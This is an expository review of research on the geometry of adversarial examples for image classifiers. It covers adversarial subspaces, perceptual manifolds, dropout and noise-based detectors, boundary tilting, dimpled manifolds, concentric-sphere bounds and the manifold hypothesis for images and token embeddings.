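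"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these large connected regions to the network's nearly linear behaviour. If a score is w · x, changing the input by η raises the score by w · η. Any η with a positive component along w therefore raises the score, and if it is long enough, it moves the input across the decision boundary. A linear classifier's errors therefore fill half-spaces rather than pockets.

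They also argued from transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to be misclassified by another. If errors occurred only at scattered points, separately trained networks would be unlikely to share them. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear RBF network, which responds only near particular points. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

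The plot follows one image along one line, so it shows that an adversarial region can be long but not that it is wide. At the far end of the line, ε is so large that the image no longer looks like a 4 or any other digit, so it isn't adversarial in the usual sense.

### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr and colleagues measured the width by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes to an image would each fool the classifier. If g is the gradient of the loss at the image, a small change r raises the loss by about r · g. Suppose that an increase of γ is enough to change the label, and that the attacker can move the image an L2 distance of at most ε. The problem is then to find as many perpendicular changes as possible within that distance that each satisfy r · g ≥ γ.

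For changes of the full length ε, this is a condition on angles. The cosine of the angle between r and g must be at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The preprint prints this ratio upside down, which must be a slip, because the result that follows needs a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible number of perpendicular changes is

k = min( ⌊1/α²⌋, d )

where d is the dimension of the input space and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The upper limit comes from Pythagoras's theorem: the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if each is at least α², there can be no more than 1/α² of them. To reach the limit, one arranges the directions symmetrically around the gradient, as the three edges at a cube's corner surround its long diagonal. Each of the k directions then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient.

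With α = 0.15, 1/α² is 44.4, so up to 44 directions can fit, each about 81 degrees from the gradient, while α = 0.5 allows 4, each at 60 degrees. In this linear approximation, α is also the length of the shortest successful change divided by the budget. Halving the budget therefore doubles α and cuts the count to a quarter, so a count of adversarial directions is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

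Nobody knows γ in advance. Tramèr and colleagues tried several values, ran the resulting changes through the network, and kept the value that produced the most misclassified images. They then checked how many of the successful directions also fooled a second network, and how often a random point in the space spanned by the directions did so. On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, they got these averages:

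| Type of network | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second | Random points that fool the first | Random points that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The most vulnerable digits had over 200 directions. The often-repeated figure of about 25 dimensions is the 24.87 in the table, which applies to fully connected networks classifying digits. Convolutional networks, which are more common for images, shared only about two directions. The budget was also more than twice the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on MNIST.

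The random points are better evidence of contiguity than the count of 44 successful directions, because they show that the space between those directions is mostly misclassified too. With the count alone, the directions could be 44 separate spikes with correctly classified images between them. The random points don't prove that there is a single region, because the test counted any wrong label as a success, so the space could be divided among several wrong classes.

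The shape is also not really a subspace. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a subspace would have to include the unchanged image, which the network classifies correctly, and they suggest the word "cone" instead. In the linear approximation, reversing a harmful change lowers the loss, so a random mixture of the 44 directions with weights of either sign would point away from the boundary half the time. The 99% success rate implies either that the mixtures used mostly positive weights or that the network also makes errors on the opposite side. Mixtures with positive weights lie closer to the gradient than the individual directions do, so they would be expected to succeed often.

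An adversarial cone can extend in 44 perpendicular directions and still almost never be hit by random noise. In 784 dimensions, the cosine between the gradient and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036. A cosine of 0.15 is therefore 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a random direction exceeds it about once in 75,000 tries.

### How far the counts can be trusted

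The counts are lower limits that depend on the search method. On the same fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues also searched exactly within the area around each image where the network is perfectly linear, and found an average of 2.58 directions. A method that used the curvature of the loss found one. For Android malware, where each input is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no features, they divided the most influential features into separate groups of at most ten and flipped one group at a time. An average of 42 groups fooled the first network, and 22 of those also fooled the second. They did not verify that every malicious program stayed malicious and every harmless one stayed harmless after the changes, as the definition of an adversarial example requires.

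*Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the method to the max norm and to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It searched for up to 100 adversarial directions for each of 500 correctly classified photographs. Inception v3, a standard network, had more than 50 directions for 30% of the photographs. The paper also tested the same network after adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set. At the larger perturbation budgets, about 80% of the photographs then had no adversarial direction, while most of the others had 90 or more.

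The zeros arose mostly because the search missed adversarial regions that were still there. This kind of training had made the loss curve sharply near each photograph, so the gradient at the photograph itself no longer pointed toward the boundary. A one-step attack raised the network's error rate to 26.6%, but the same attack with a small random step added at the start raised it to 64.8%.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the same idea by restricting an iterated gradient attack to a random subspace, such as a random selection of pixel values. They drew a new subspace for each image. On a ResNet50 with 150,528 input values, the attack's success rate fell sharply only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

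The success rate was also very regular. It depended almost entirely on one quantity,

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here V is the subspace, X is the whole input space, and p is the norm that limits the attack. For the L2 norm, q is 2, so an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs ten times the budget. For the max norm, q is 1, and the same attacker needs a hundred times the budget. A linear classifier behaves this way. Under the max norm, each pixel adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, so the total effect is proportional to the number of pixels available. If adversarial inputs lay in small, randomly scattered pockets, there would be no reason to expect this trade-off, so the result is good independent evidence for broad regions.

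Broad regions make transfer more likely because two networks' regions have more ways to overlap, but they don't guarantee it. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then changed two central pixels so that the product of their values revealed the digit. Only the quadratic classifier could use this information. Both classifiers remained easy to fool, but adversarial examples no longer transferred between them.

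### Perceptual manifolds

All of these experiments start from a natural image and examine the inputs around it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study whole classes instead. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as cats, as the set of all possible images the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with uniform random noise, repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", and stop as soon as it passes 0.9.

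They estimated the dimension of these samples in two ways:

- The participation ratio is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.
- The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In a high-dimensional set the two distances tend to be almost equal. With too few samples the estimate is too low, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

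For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the perceptual manifolds had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, against about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, a standard network's perceptual manifolds had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for natural classes. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, showed the same pattern, and its perceptual manifold for a string of gibberish letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

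They argue that such large sets explain why adversarial examples exist: if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, then every picture of a dog is close to it. To make this precise, they model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube of images, and estimate its average squared distance from a random image:

E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

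The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the first term. The second term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions, where R is its typical radius. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and only 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. Salvatore and colleagues put the total at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones, compared with an average squared distance of 512 between two random images.

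The trend is convincing, but the distances are much too large for an adversarial attack. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while Carlini and Wagner's attack moved CIFAR-10 images an average of 0.169. The formula also applies to a random image and a randomly placed ellipsoid, but a trained classifier's boundaries are not placed at random around natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and noise images had to move further to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and correlated with the distances from noise. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250.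 In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the samples were recognisable for horse, dog and deer, which had ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

These results are correlations. Training a network to resist small input changes pushes its boundaries away from the data, which could both reduce the dimension and increase the distance without one causing the other.

### Does the method inflate the dimension?

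The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its true participation ratio is 3,072. An estimate from N samples in D dimensions comes out lower, at about D / (1 + D/N), because sampling error makes some directions look more variable than others. With a million samples, the number Salvatore and colleagues used, uniform noise would give about 3,063. In the 150,528 dimensions of their ImageNet images, it would give about 131,000.

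Both figures nearly match those measured for standard networks, because noise images needed only a small change before these networks confidently classified them as cats. The resulting samples were still essentially noise. They looked like static and had the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The participation ratio therefore describes the starting images more than the shape of the class. The small size of the change is more informative, because it means that almost any noise image has a confidently labelled "cat" very close to it.

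The robust networks started from the same kind of noise and ended with ratios of about 250, so the starting noise can't explain everything. This makes the comparison between networks more trustworthy than the figure for any standard network.

The participation ratio also ignores whether the space between samples belongs to the class, a weakness that matters more for contiguity. It measures only how widely the samples spread. Thin lines along each of the 3,072 coordinate axes would have a ratio of 3,072, although each line has only one dimension. Tiny pockets scattered evenly through the cube would have the same ratio. A high ratio is therefore compatible with both scattered pockets and large connected regions. The nearest-neighbour estimate suits the question better, but it was still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million samples.

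Each of these perceptual manifolds has dimension 3,072, because it contains a small ball around each of its images, and a ball extends in all directions. The set of images that people accept as a cat also has dimension 3,072, since a cat photograph with faint noise on any pixel still shows a cat. Comparing all the images that a network accepts as a cat with only the existing cat photographs exaggerates the gap between networks and people. A fairer comparison would use all the images that people accept as a cat, but nobody has measured that set.

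Work on decision boundaries provides better evidence that the regions are connected. Salvatore and colleagues cite a study by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others that describes a network's class regions as connected but not convex. If so, the part of the "ostrich" region that contains altered photographs of other things is joined to the part that contains photographs of real ostriches. An adversarial region would then be an extension of an ordinary class region, and a detector would have to find where the extension begins.

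### Huge in volume, rarely visited

Adversarial regions can have low probability and still be enormous, because their probability depends on where natural data fall and their volume does not.

Suppose that handwritten digits lie within 0.1 of a flat 12-dimensional surface in each of the 772 directions that lead off it, so that they occupy a strip 0.2 wide in each direction, out of a full range of 1. The overlap of all these strips fills 0.2⁷⁷² of the cube of possible images, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁰. The network could assign any labels to the rest of the cube. A region covering a tenth of the cube could lie entirely outside the overlap, in which case it would contain about one in ten uniformly random images but no handwritten digits.

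Real networks divide up this empty space in a similar way. When Goodfellow and colleagues repeated their noise test with 1,000 images on a CIFAR-10 network, the network gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of them. It labelled 49.7% of those as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. The network's frog region must therefore include a large share of all noise images, although no frog photograph looks like noise.

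This also clears up an apparent disagreement. Tramèr and colleagues write that adversarial examples occupy a negligible fraction of the input space, while Goodfellow and colleagues write that most of the space consists of adversarial and "rubbish class" examples (inputs that show nothing recognisable). Adversarial examples are by definition close to natural images, and the small balls around all natural images have very little total volume, but the regions containing adversarial examples can extend far beyond those balls.

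### Detection by stability under noise or dropout

Adding a little noise to a natural image usually doesn't change the label a classifier gives it, but it may change the label of an adversarial image that is only just across a decision boundary. A detector can therefore classify many noisy copies of an input and flag the input if the labels differ.

How well this works depends on how far past the boundary the image lies. Suppose the boundary is flat and 2.05 away from the original digit, and the detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. If the attack stops 0.05 past the boundary, each noisy copy has a 31% chance of crossing back. With 20 copies, the detector would miss the attack only about once in 1,600 tries. If the attack continues to 0.5 past the boundary, the chance for each copy falls to about one in 3.5 million, so all 20 copies will almost certainly keep the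 same label and the detector will miss the attack. Going that far increases the total change to the image from 2.10 to 2.55, or by about a fifth.

Dropout detectors apply the same idea to the network instead of the image, by switching off random units. For L runs, Carlini and Wagner write the uncertainty as

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

where Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from one randomised run. If every run gives the same answer, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one class and half are certain of another, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector flags any input whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

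Feinman and colleagues added this signal because their density detector misses adversarial images that lie close to the training data of the wrong class. The signal can catch such an image if it is also near the boundary. They expected detection to be very hard if the image lay far from the boundary, in what they draw as a "pocket".

The dropout detector did well against attackers who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 96% of one-step and saliency-map attacks on MNIST with fewer than 1% false positives. It also caught 75% of the examples from their attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the kernel density detector had failed. Their attack, at its lowest confidence setting, produces the shallow examples that this detector is best at finding.

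Attacks that go deeper have the opposite effect. The table below combines two sets of CIFAR-10 results. Feinman and colleagues measured how often an attack raised the model's uncertainty about an image, and Ma and colleagues measured the AUC of a detector that used only this uncertainty.

| Attack | More uncertain than the original | AUC, detector trained on the same attack | AUC, detector trained on the one-step attack |
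|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 74.7% | 70.53% | 70.53% |
| Basic iterative method, stopped at the boundary | 83.4% | 81.60% | 81.67% |
| Basic iterative method, run well past the boundary | 4.0% | 97.32% | 2.65% |
| Saliency-map attack | 93.5% | 87.36% | 86.79% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 92.9% | 91.39% | 91.27% |

The two AUCs for the long-running attack, 97.32% and 2.65%, add up to almost exactly 100%. The uncertainty score separates these images from natural ones nearly perfectly, but in the reverse direction. A detector trained on the one-step attack flags images with high uncertainty, but these images have been pushed far past the boundary and have unusually low uncertainty.

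How deep an attack goes varies with the network and the budget. On MNIST, Ma and colleagues got an AUC of only 32.37% against the one-step attack, even with a detector trained on it. Feinman and colleagues had earlier found that 92.2% of their one-step MNIST examples had higher uncertainty than the originals. A one-step attack can also overshoot because it always uses its full budget.

Attackers have a reason to push images deep into an adversarial region even if they don't know about the detector. Tramèr and colleagues measured one pair of MNIST networks in which the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was typically within 0.32 of the first. An attacker who can't access the target network can attack a substitute and move the image a little further than needed to fool it, so that the image also crosses the target's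 boundary. The extra distance makes transfer more reliable and the image more stable under noise and dropout.

Flagging images with unusually high or unusually low uncertainty would catch both the shallow and the very deep attacks in the table, but an attacker can still evade this check in a large connected region. Uncertainty changes continuously as an image moves from the region's boundary into its interior. If it starts above the range for natural images and ends below it, it must pass through that range on the way, and the attacker can stop there.

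## Do adversarial inputs leave the data manifold?

An attack that evades an uncertainty check may still be detectable if it pushes the image off the data manifold, and many detectors depend on this. Nearly all attacks push images off the manifold, but so does almost any other change to the pixels, which limits how useful this property is for detection.

### Tangent and normal parts

Let M be the data manifold, k its dimension and d the dimension of the input space. The distance from an image x′ to M is the distance to the nearest point on it, which mathematicians call the projection of x′:

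dist(x′, M) = min over y in M of ‖x′ − y‖

Close to a natural image x, a smooth surface looks flat. The k directions that run along it form the tangent space at x, and the d − k directions perpendicular to those form the normal space. Every perturbation δ is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and Pythagoras's theorem relates their lengths:

‖δ‖² = ‖δ_tangent‖² + ‖δ_normal‖²

Slanting a handwritten digit slightly is a change in a tangent direction, because people write slanted digits, while speckling its black background is a change in a normal direction. If δ is small, the perturbed input's distance from the manifold is about the length of δ's normal part. A long tangent step also leaves a curved surface, but more slowly. For example, a step of length t along the tangent to a circle of radius R ends about t²/(2R) from the circle.

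An image can be far from the data manifold and still lie deep inside one of the perceptual manifolds that Salvatore and colleagues measured.

### Boundary tilting

Tilting a linear classifier's boundary is guaranteed to leave every label unchanged only if the data do not vary at all in the direction of the tilt. Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so Tanay and Griffin also calculated the cost of tilting when the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Let θ be the tilt toward a low-variance direction, and let r be the standard deviation of the data in that direction divided by their standard deviation perpendicular to the untilted boundary. Increasing the tilt from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the labels of this fraction of the data:

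(1/π) · [ arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁) ]

With r = 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the untilted boundary lies squarely between the averages of the two classes, the same tilt brings it about six times closer to both. The classifier's accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker needs a much smaller step, mostly in a direction in which natural data barely vary.

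A boundary does not necessarily tilt, even when tilting would not reduce accuracy. Tanay and Griffin found that the tilt of a support vector machine depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. With too little regularisation, the classifier tilted along low-variance directions to fit stray training images. They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an image crosses the boundary only if its right half changes colour, which also changes its true class. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers, whereas a deep network's boundary can curve.

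### Codimension

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) explain adversarial examples without assuming a flat decision boundary. They surround the manifold with a tube containing every point within ε of it. A robust classifier has to label the whole tube correctly. The tube has d dimensions, but the training data all come from the manifold, which has only k.

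Their PLANES dataset shows how little of the tube the training data cover. It consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares, 2 apart. With a grid of 450 training points, every point on both squares is within 1 of a training point. But their volume formula implies that, in a 100-dimensional space, balls of radius 1 around those training points fill at most 3.5% of the radius-1 tube around the squares, and this share shrinks as the codimension grows. Adversarial training in such balls therefore leaves most of the tube unconstrained. In their experiments, attacks on adversarially trained networks needed smaller changes as the codimension increased.

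High codimension gives an attacker more directions off the data manifold to try, but whether they work depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the PLANES dataset at any codimension tested. If the training points are dense, the region of inputs closest to each one extends far in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, so a step straight off the manifold usually leaves the nearest training point, and therefore the label, unchanged.

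An earlier experiment by Tanay and Griffin also suggests that extra dimensions alone do not make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, added a little noise to every pixel, and trained a linear classifier on each size. The L2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the larger digits seemed no easier to attack despite having over 50 times as many dimensions.

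### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a mechanism for how training produces nearby boundaries. Imagine natural images as a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with pictures of cats and guacamole scattered over it. One might expect a network to separate them with vertical walls. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead goes through two phases:

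- In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves until it lies almost flat against the sheet.
- In the slower dimpling phase, it develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole.

Every cat image then has a large region labeled "guacamole" a short distance beneath it. This would explain why the perturbation that changes the label from cat to guacamole looks like noise instead of something green, since it is roughly perpendicular to the direction of real guacamole pictures.

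The boundaries of small networks trained on a line in a square, and on a flat sheet in a cube, did develop this way. The evidence from real images is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. Shamir and colleagues note that the distance was already quite small before training.

The model also implies that adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of boundaries near CIFAR-10 test images and found that adversarial training flattened the boundaries. This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, since a deep dimple could be flat at the bottom, where they measured, and bend sharply at its rim.

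Paiton and colleagues also searched around each of 100 test images for 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was as close as possible. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. If natural CIFAR-10 images of one class lie on a surface of about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, at most about 20 of those 50 directions can run along it. The boundary must therefore be close in many directions that lead at least partly off the surface. All three accounts predict this, so the result doesn't favour any of them.

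### Measuring the distance on a known manifold

Testing whether attacks leave the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) therefore made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random and draws it as a 28 by 28 pixel image. Six numbers determine the image once the letter and typeface are fixed.

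Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and stopping as soon as the predicted label changed. To project an attacked image back onto the manifold, they kept its letter and typeface and searched for the six numbers that produced the closest picture. The search almost always returned the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about the same as the size of the perturbation, and they concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost perpendicular direction.

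They repeated the test on EMNIST, a larger MNIST-style set of handwritten characters. Its manifold is unknown, so they approximated it near each image by a flat space through the original image and 50 nearest neighbours. The adversarial image's distance from this flat space was again about the size of the perturbation. They found the same on Fashion-MNIST.

They also gave a theoretical reason. If training has made the classifier's loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near an image, the loss doesn't change in any tangent direction. Its gradient is therefore perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient must start out in that direction.

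### Random noise leaves the manifold too

The measurements of Stutz and colleagues are good evidence that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. This helps detection only if leaving the manifold distinguishes attacks from harmless changes, and a short calculation shows that it does not.

In a random direction, the squared length is on average spread equally over all d dimensions, so the tangent part accounts for k/d of it. For a 20-dimensional surface in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that share is 20/3,072, or 0.65%. The tangent part's length is the square root of this, about 8% of the total, and the normal part's is 99.7%, so random noise leaves the surface at about 85 degrees.

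The same calculation applies to the experiments of Stutz and colleagues. The FONTS manifold has six dimensions out of 784, so random noise would move an image off it by 99.6% of the noise's length. For EMNIST, whose manifold is approximated with 50 dimensions, the figure is 97%. Their histograms compare attacked images with natural test images and with adversarial examples restricted to the manifold, but not with noisy images, which would have looked almost the same as the attacked ones in the histograms.

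Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the angle between one-step attacks and the normal space on a dataset of two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The last column of this table gives the figure expected for a random direction, which they did not report:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
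| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

In low codimension, the attacks are more perpendicular to the surface than random noise would be. At codimension 100 most of that difference is gone, and at 500 the attacks are less perpendicular than the noise. Images have codimensions in the hundreds or thousands, so the bottom rows are the relevant ones.

Shamir and colleagues included a random baseline. They approximated the data manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and found the tangent directions by varying the code slightly. They then divided the length of each attack by the length of its tangent part, so a higher ratio means the attack is closer to perpendicular to the manifold. They also ran attacks that could move only along the approximated manifold and compared how far these and the unrestricted attacks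 had to go.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for the attack | Distance needed along the surface, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 times |

The attacks were slightly more perpendicular to the data manifold than random noise on CIFAR-10, but not on the other datasets. On MNIST, the tangent part was nearly twice as long as expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues suggest this is because a linear classifier can do well on MNIST.

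The last column mostly repeats the column before it, so it adds little separate evidence that attacks avoid the surface. If the boundary is flat and the tangent part is 1/R of the shortest attack, an attacker who can move only in tangent directions must go R times as far. The two columns agree closely. Restricting the attacker to a random subspace of the same dimension would also increase the distance. Under Godfrey and colleagues' rule for the L2 norm, it would multiply the distance by the ratio for a random direction, which is about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. Attacks along the surface must go farther mainly because the surface has few dimensions.

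The autoencoder adds some uncertainty to these figures. Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, while their unrestricted attacks moved the images only about 0.3. Their mean squared error of 0.0001 would imply a reconstruction distance of about 0.55, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. With either figure, they measured the tangent directions at a point further from the original image than the adversarial example was.

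An attack differs from noise of the same size in its direction perpendicular to the manifold, since only a few of those directions change the label. Distance from the manifold does not measure that direction.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Some adversarial examples never leave the surface. Defining them takes care, because a path along the manifold from a handwritten 5 can eventually reach a genuine 6, and a classifier that calls it a 6 is right. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y as a perturbed version x̃, also on the manifold, for which

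f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

Here f is the classifier and p is the true data distribution. The classifier gives the wrong label even though the original class is still the most likely.

On FONTS, they searched for such images by changing the numbers that generate each letter. On the other datasets, they trained a generative model for each class to turn a short code into an image of that class, then changed each number in the code by at most 0.3. The resulting changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, were meaningful to a person. These images were also much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

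Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on images that could have occurred naturally. The relationship between test error and on-manifold attack success was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, training on them should reduce the test error, and it did, most of all on FONTS with few training images.

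Even a detector that measures distance from the data manifold perfectly can't catch adversarial examples that lie on the manifold, because their distance is zero. Such a detector therefore depends on the classifier making few mistakes on natural data.

### Two concentric spheres

An attacker can still succeed when a classifier makes very few mistakes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known by its earlier title *Adversarial Spheres*, studied a problem with a simple, exactly known manifold. The data lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

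"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points to distinguish between two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack then searched for errors on the spheres themselves, rescaling the point after each gradient step to its original distance from the centre so that it stayed on its sphere and its true class could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

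Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the sphere have to be close. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The reason is that any one coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever way one draws it. The errors are furthest from everything else when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the sphere reaches almost to the equator.

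With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling the limit would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23, not far above the network's 0.18.

If the same were true of real images, adversarial examples would have no distinguishing property to detect. Gilmer and colleagues state that on the spheres, most errors are a small step from a correctly classified point, so there is nothing "special" about the ones an attacker finds.

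There are good reasons to doubt that images behave like this. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, since even 50 million points are sparse on a 499-dimensional surface. In their own experiments, the training points covered the manifold densely and adversarial examples still appeared off it. Gilmer and colleagues' attack failed to find errors when they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions.

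Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force the errors to be this close. MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier could in theory keep its errors far out along one of the directions with the most variation.

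*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2018) generalised the argument from the spheres. It relies on the concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather near the edge of any large set. If a region covers at least half of a unit sphere in n dimensions, the fraction of the sphere more than ε away from that region shrinks roughly like exp(−nε²/2). So if the classifier assigns at least half of the sphere to other classes, nearly every point of a given class is within ε of a point with a wrong label.

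This conclusion depends on how widely the class is spread. If its density is at most V times the uniform density, the chance that one of its images is safe is at most about V · exp(−nε²/2). For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 0.0000002, so a class spread evenly over the sphere would be almost entirely vulnerable. But a class confined to a thin layer around a low-dimensional surface has a very large V, so the argument applies less to images the more closely they fit the manifold hypothesis. If a class occupied 10⁻⁵⁴⁰ of the space, like the strip of handwritten digits described earlier, V would be at least 10⁵⁴⁰ and the bound would guarantee nothing.

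### Is there a manifold to leave?

The manifold hypothesis can't be exactly true of stored photographs, because rounding to 256 brightness levels introduces a typical error of about 0.0011 per value. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this adds up to an L2 distance of about 0.06. Camera noise of one brightness level would move the image by about 0.22, which is more than the average distance of 0.169 that Carlini and Wagner's attack moves an image. Natural photographs may therefore lie as far from any smooth surface as adversarial ones do.

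It is more realistic to think of the data manifold as a layer with some thickness. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that link images and text, assumes only that clean embeddings lie within a distance α of a manifold. Under this assumption, a detector that uses distance alone can identify an attack only if it moves an input's embedding more than α away from the manifold.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the hypothesis directly for text in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. A language model stores each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, so its vocabulary is a set of points in a space with up to several thousand dimensions. Robinson and colleagues counted how many tokens lay within a radius r of a given token as r increased. On a smooth surface of dimension k, the count grows like rᵏ, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope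 k. Near the token "#" in GPT2, for example, the slope was about 53. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

They also tested a looser hypothesis, that the data lie on a fibre bundle, which resembles a surface with some thickness. At small radii, the count grows in every direction, including across the thickness. At larger radii, it can grow only along the surface, so the slope may fall as the radius increases but should never rise.

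All four models tested (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B) had tokens that failed the manifold test, and all except Pythia6.9B also had tokens that failed the looser test. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but their irregular tokens differed considerably, so the irregularities come partly from training. Many of the irregular tokens were word fragments or tokens that can appear only at the start of a word.

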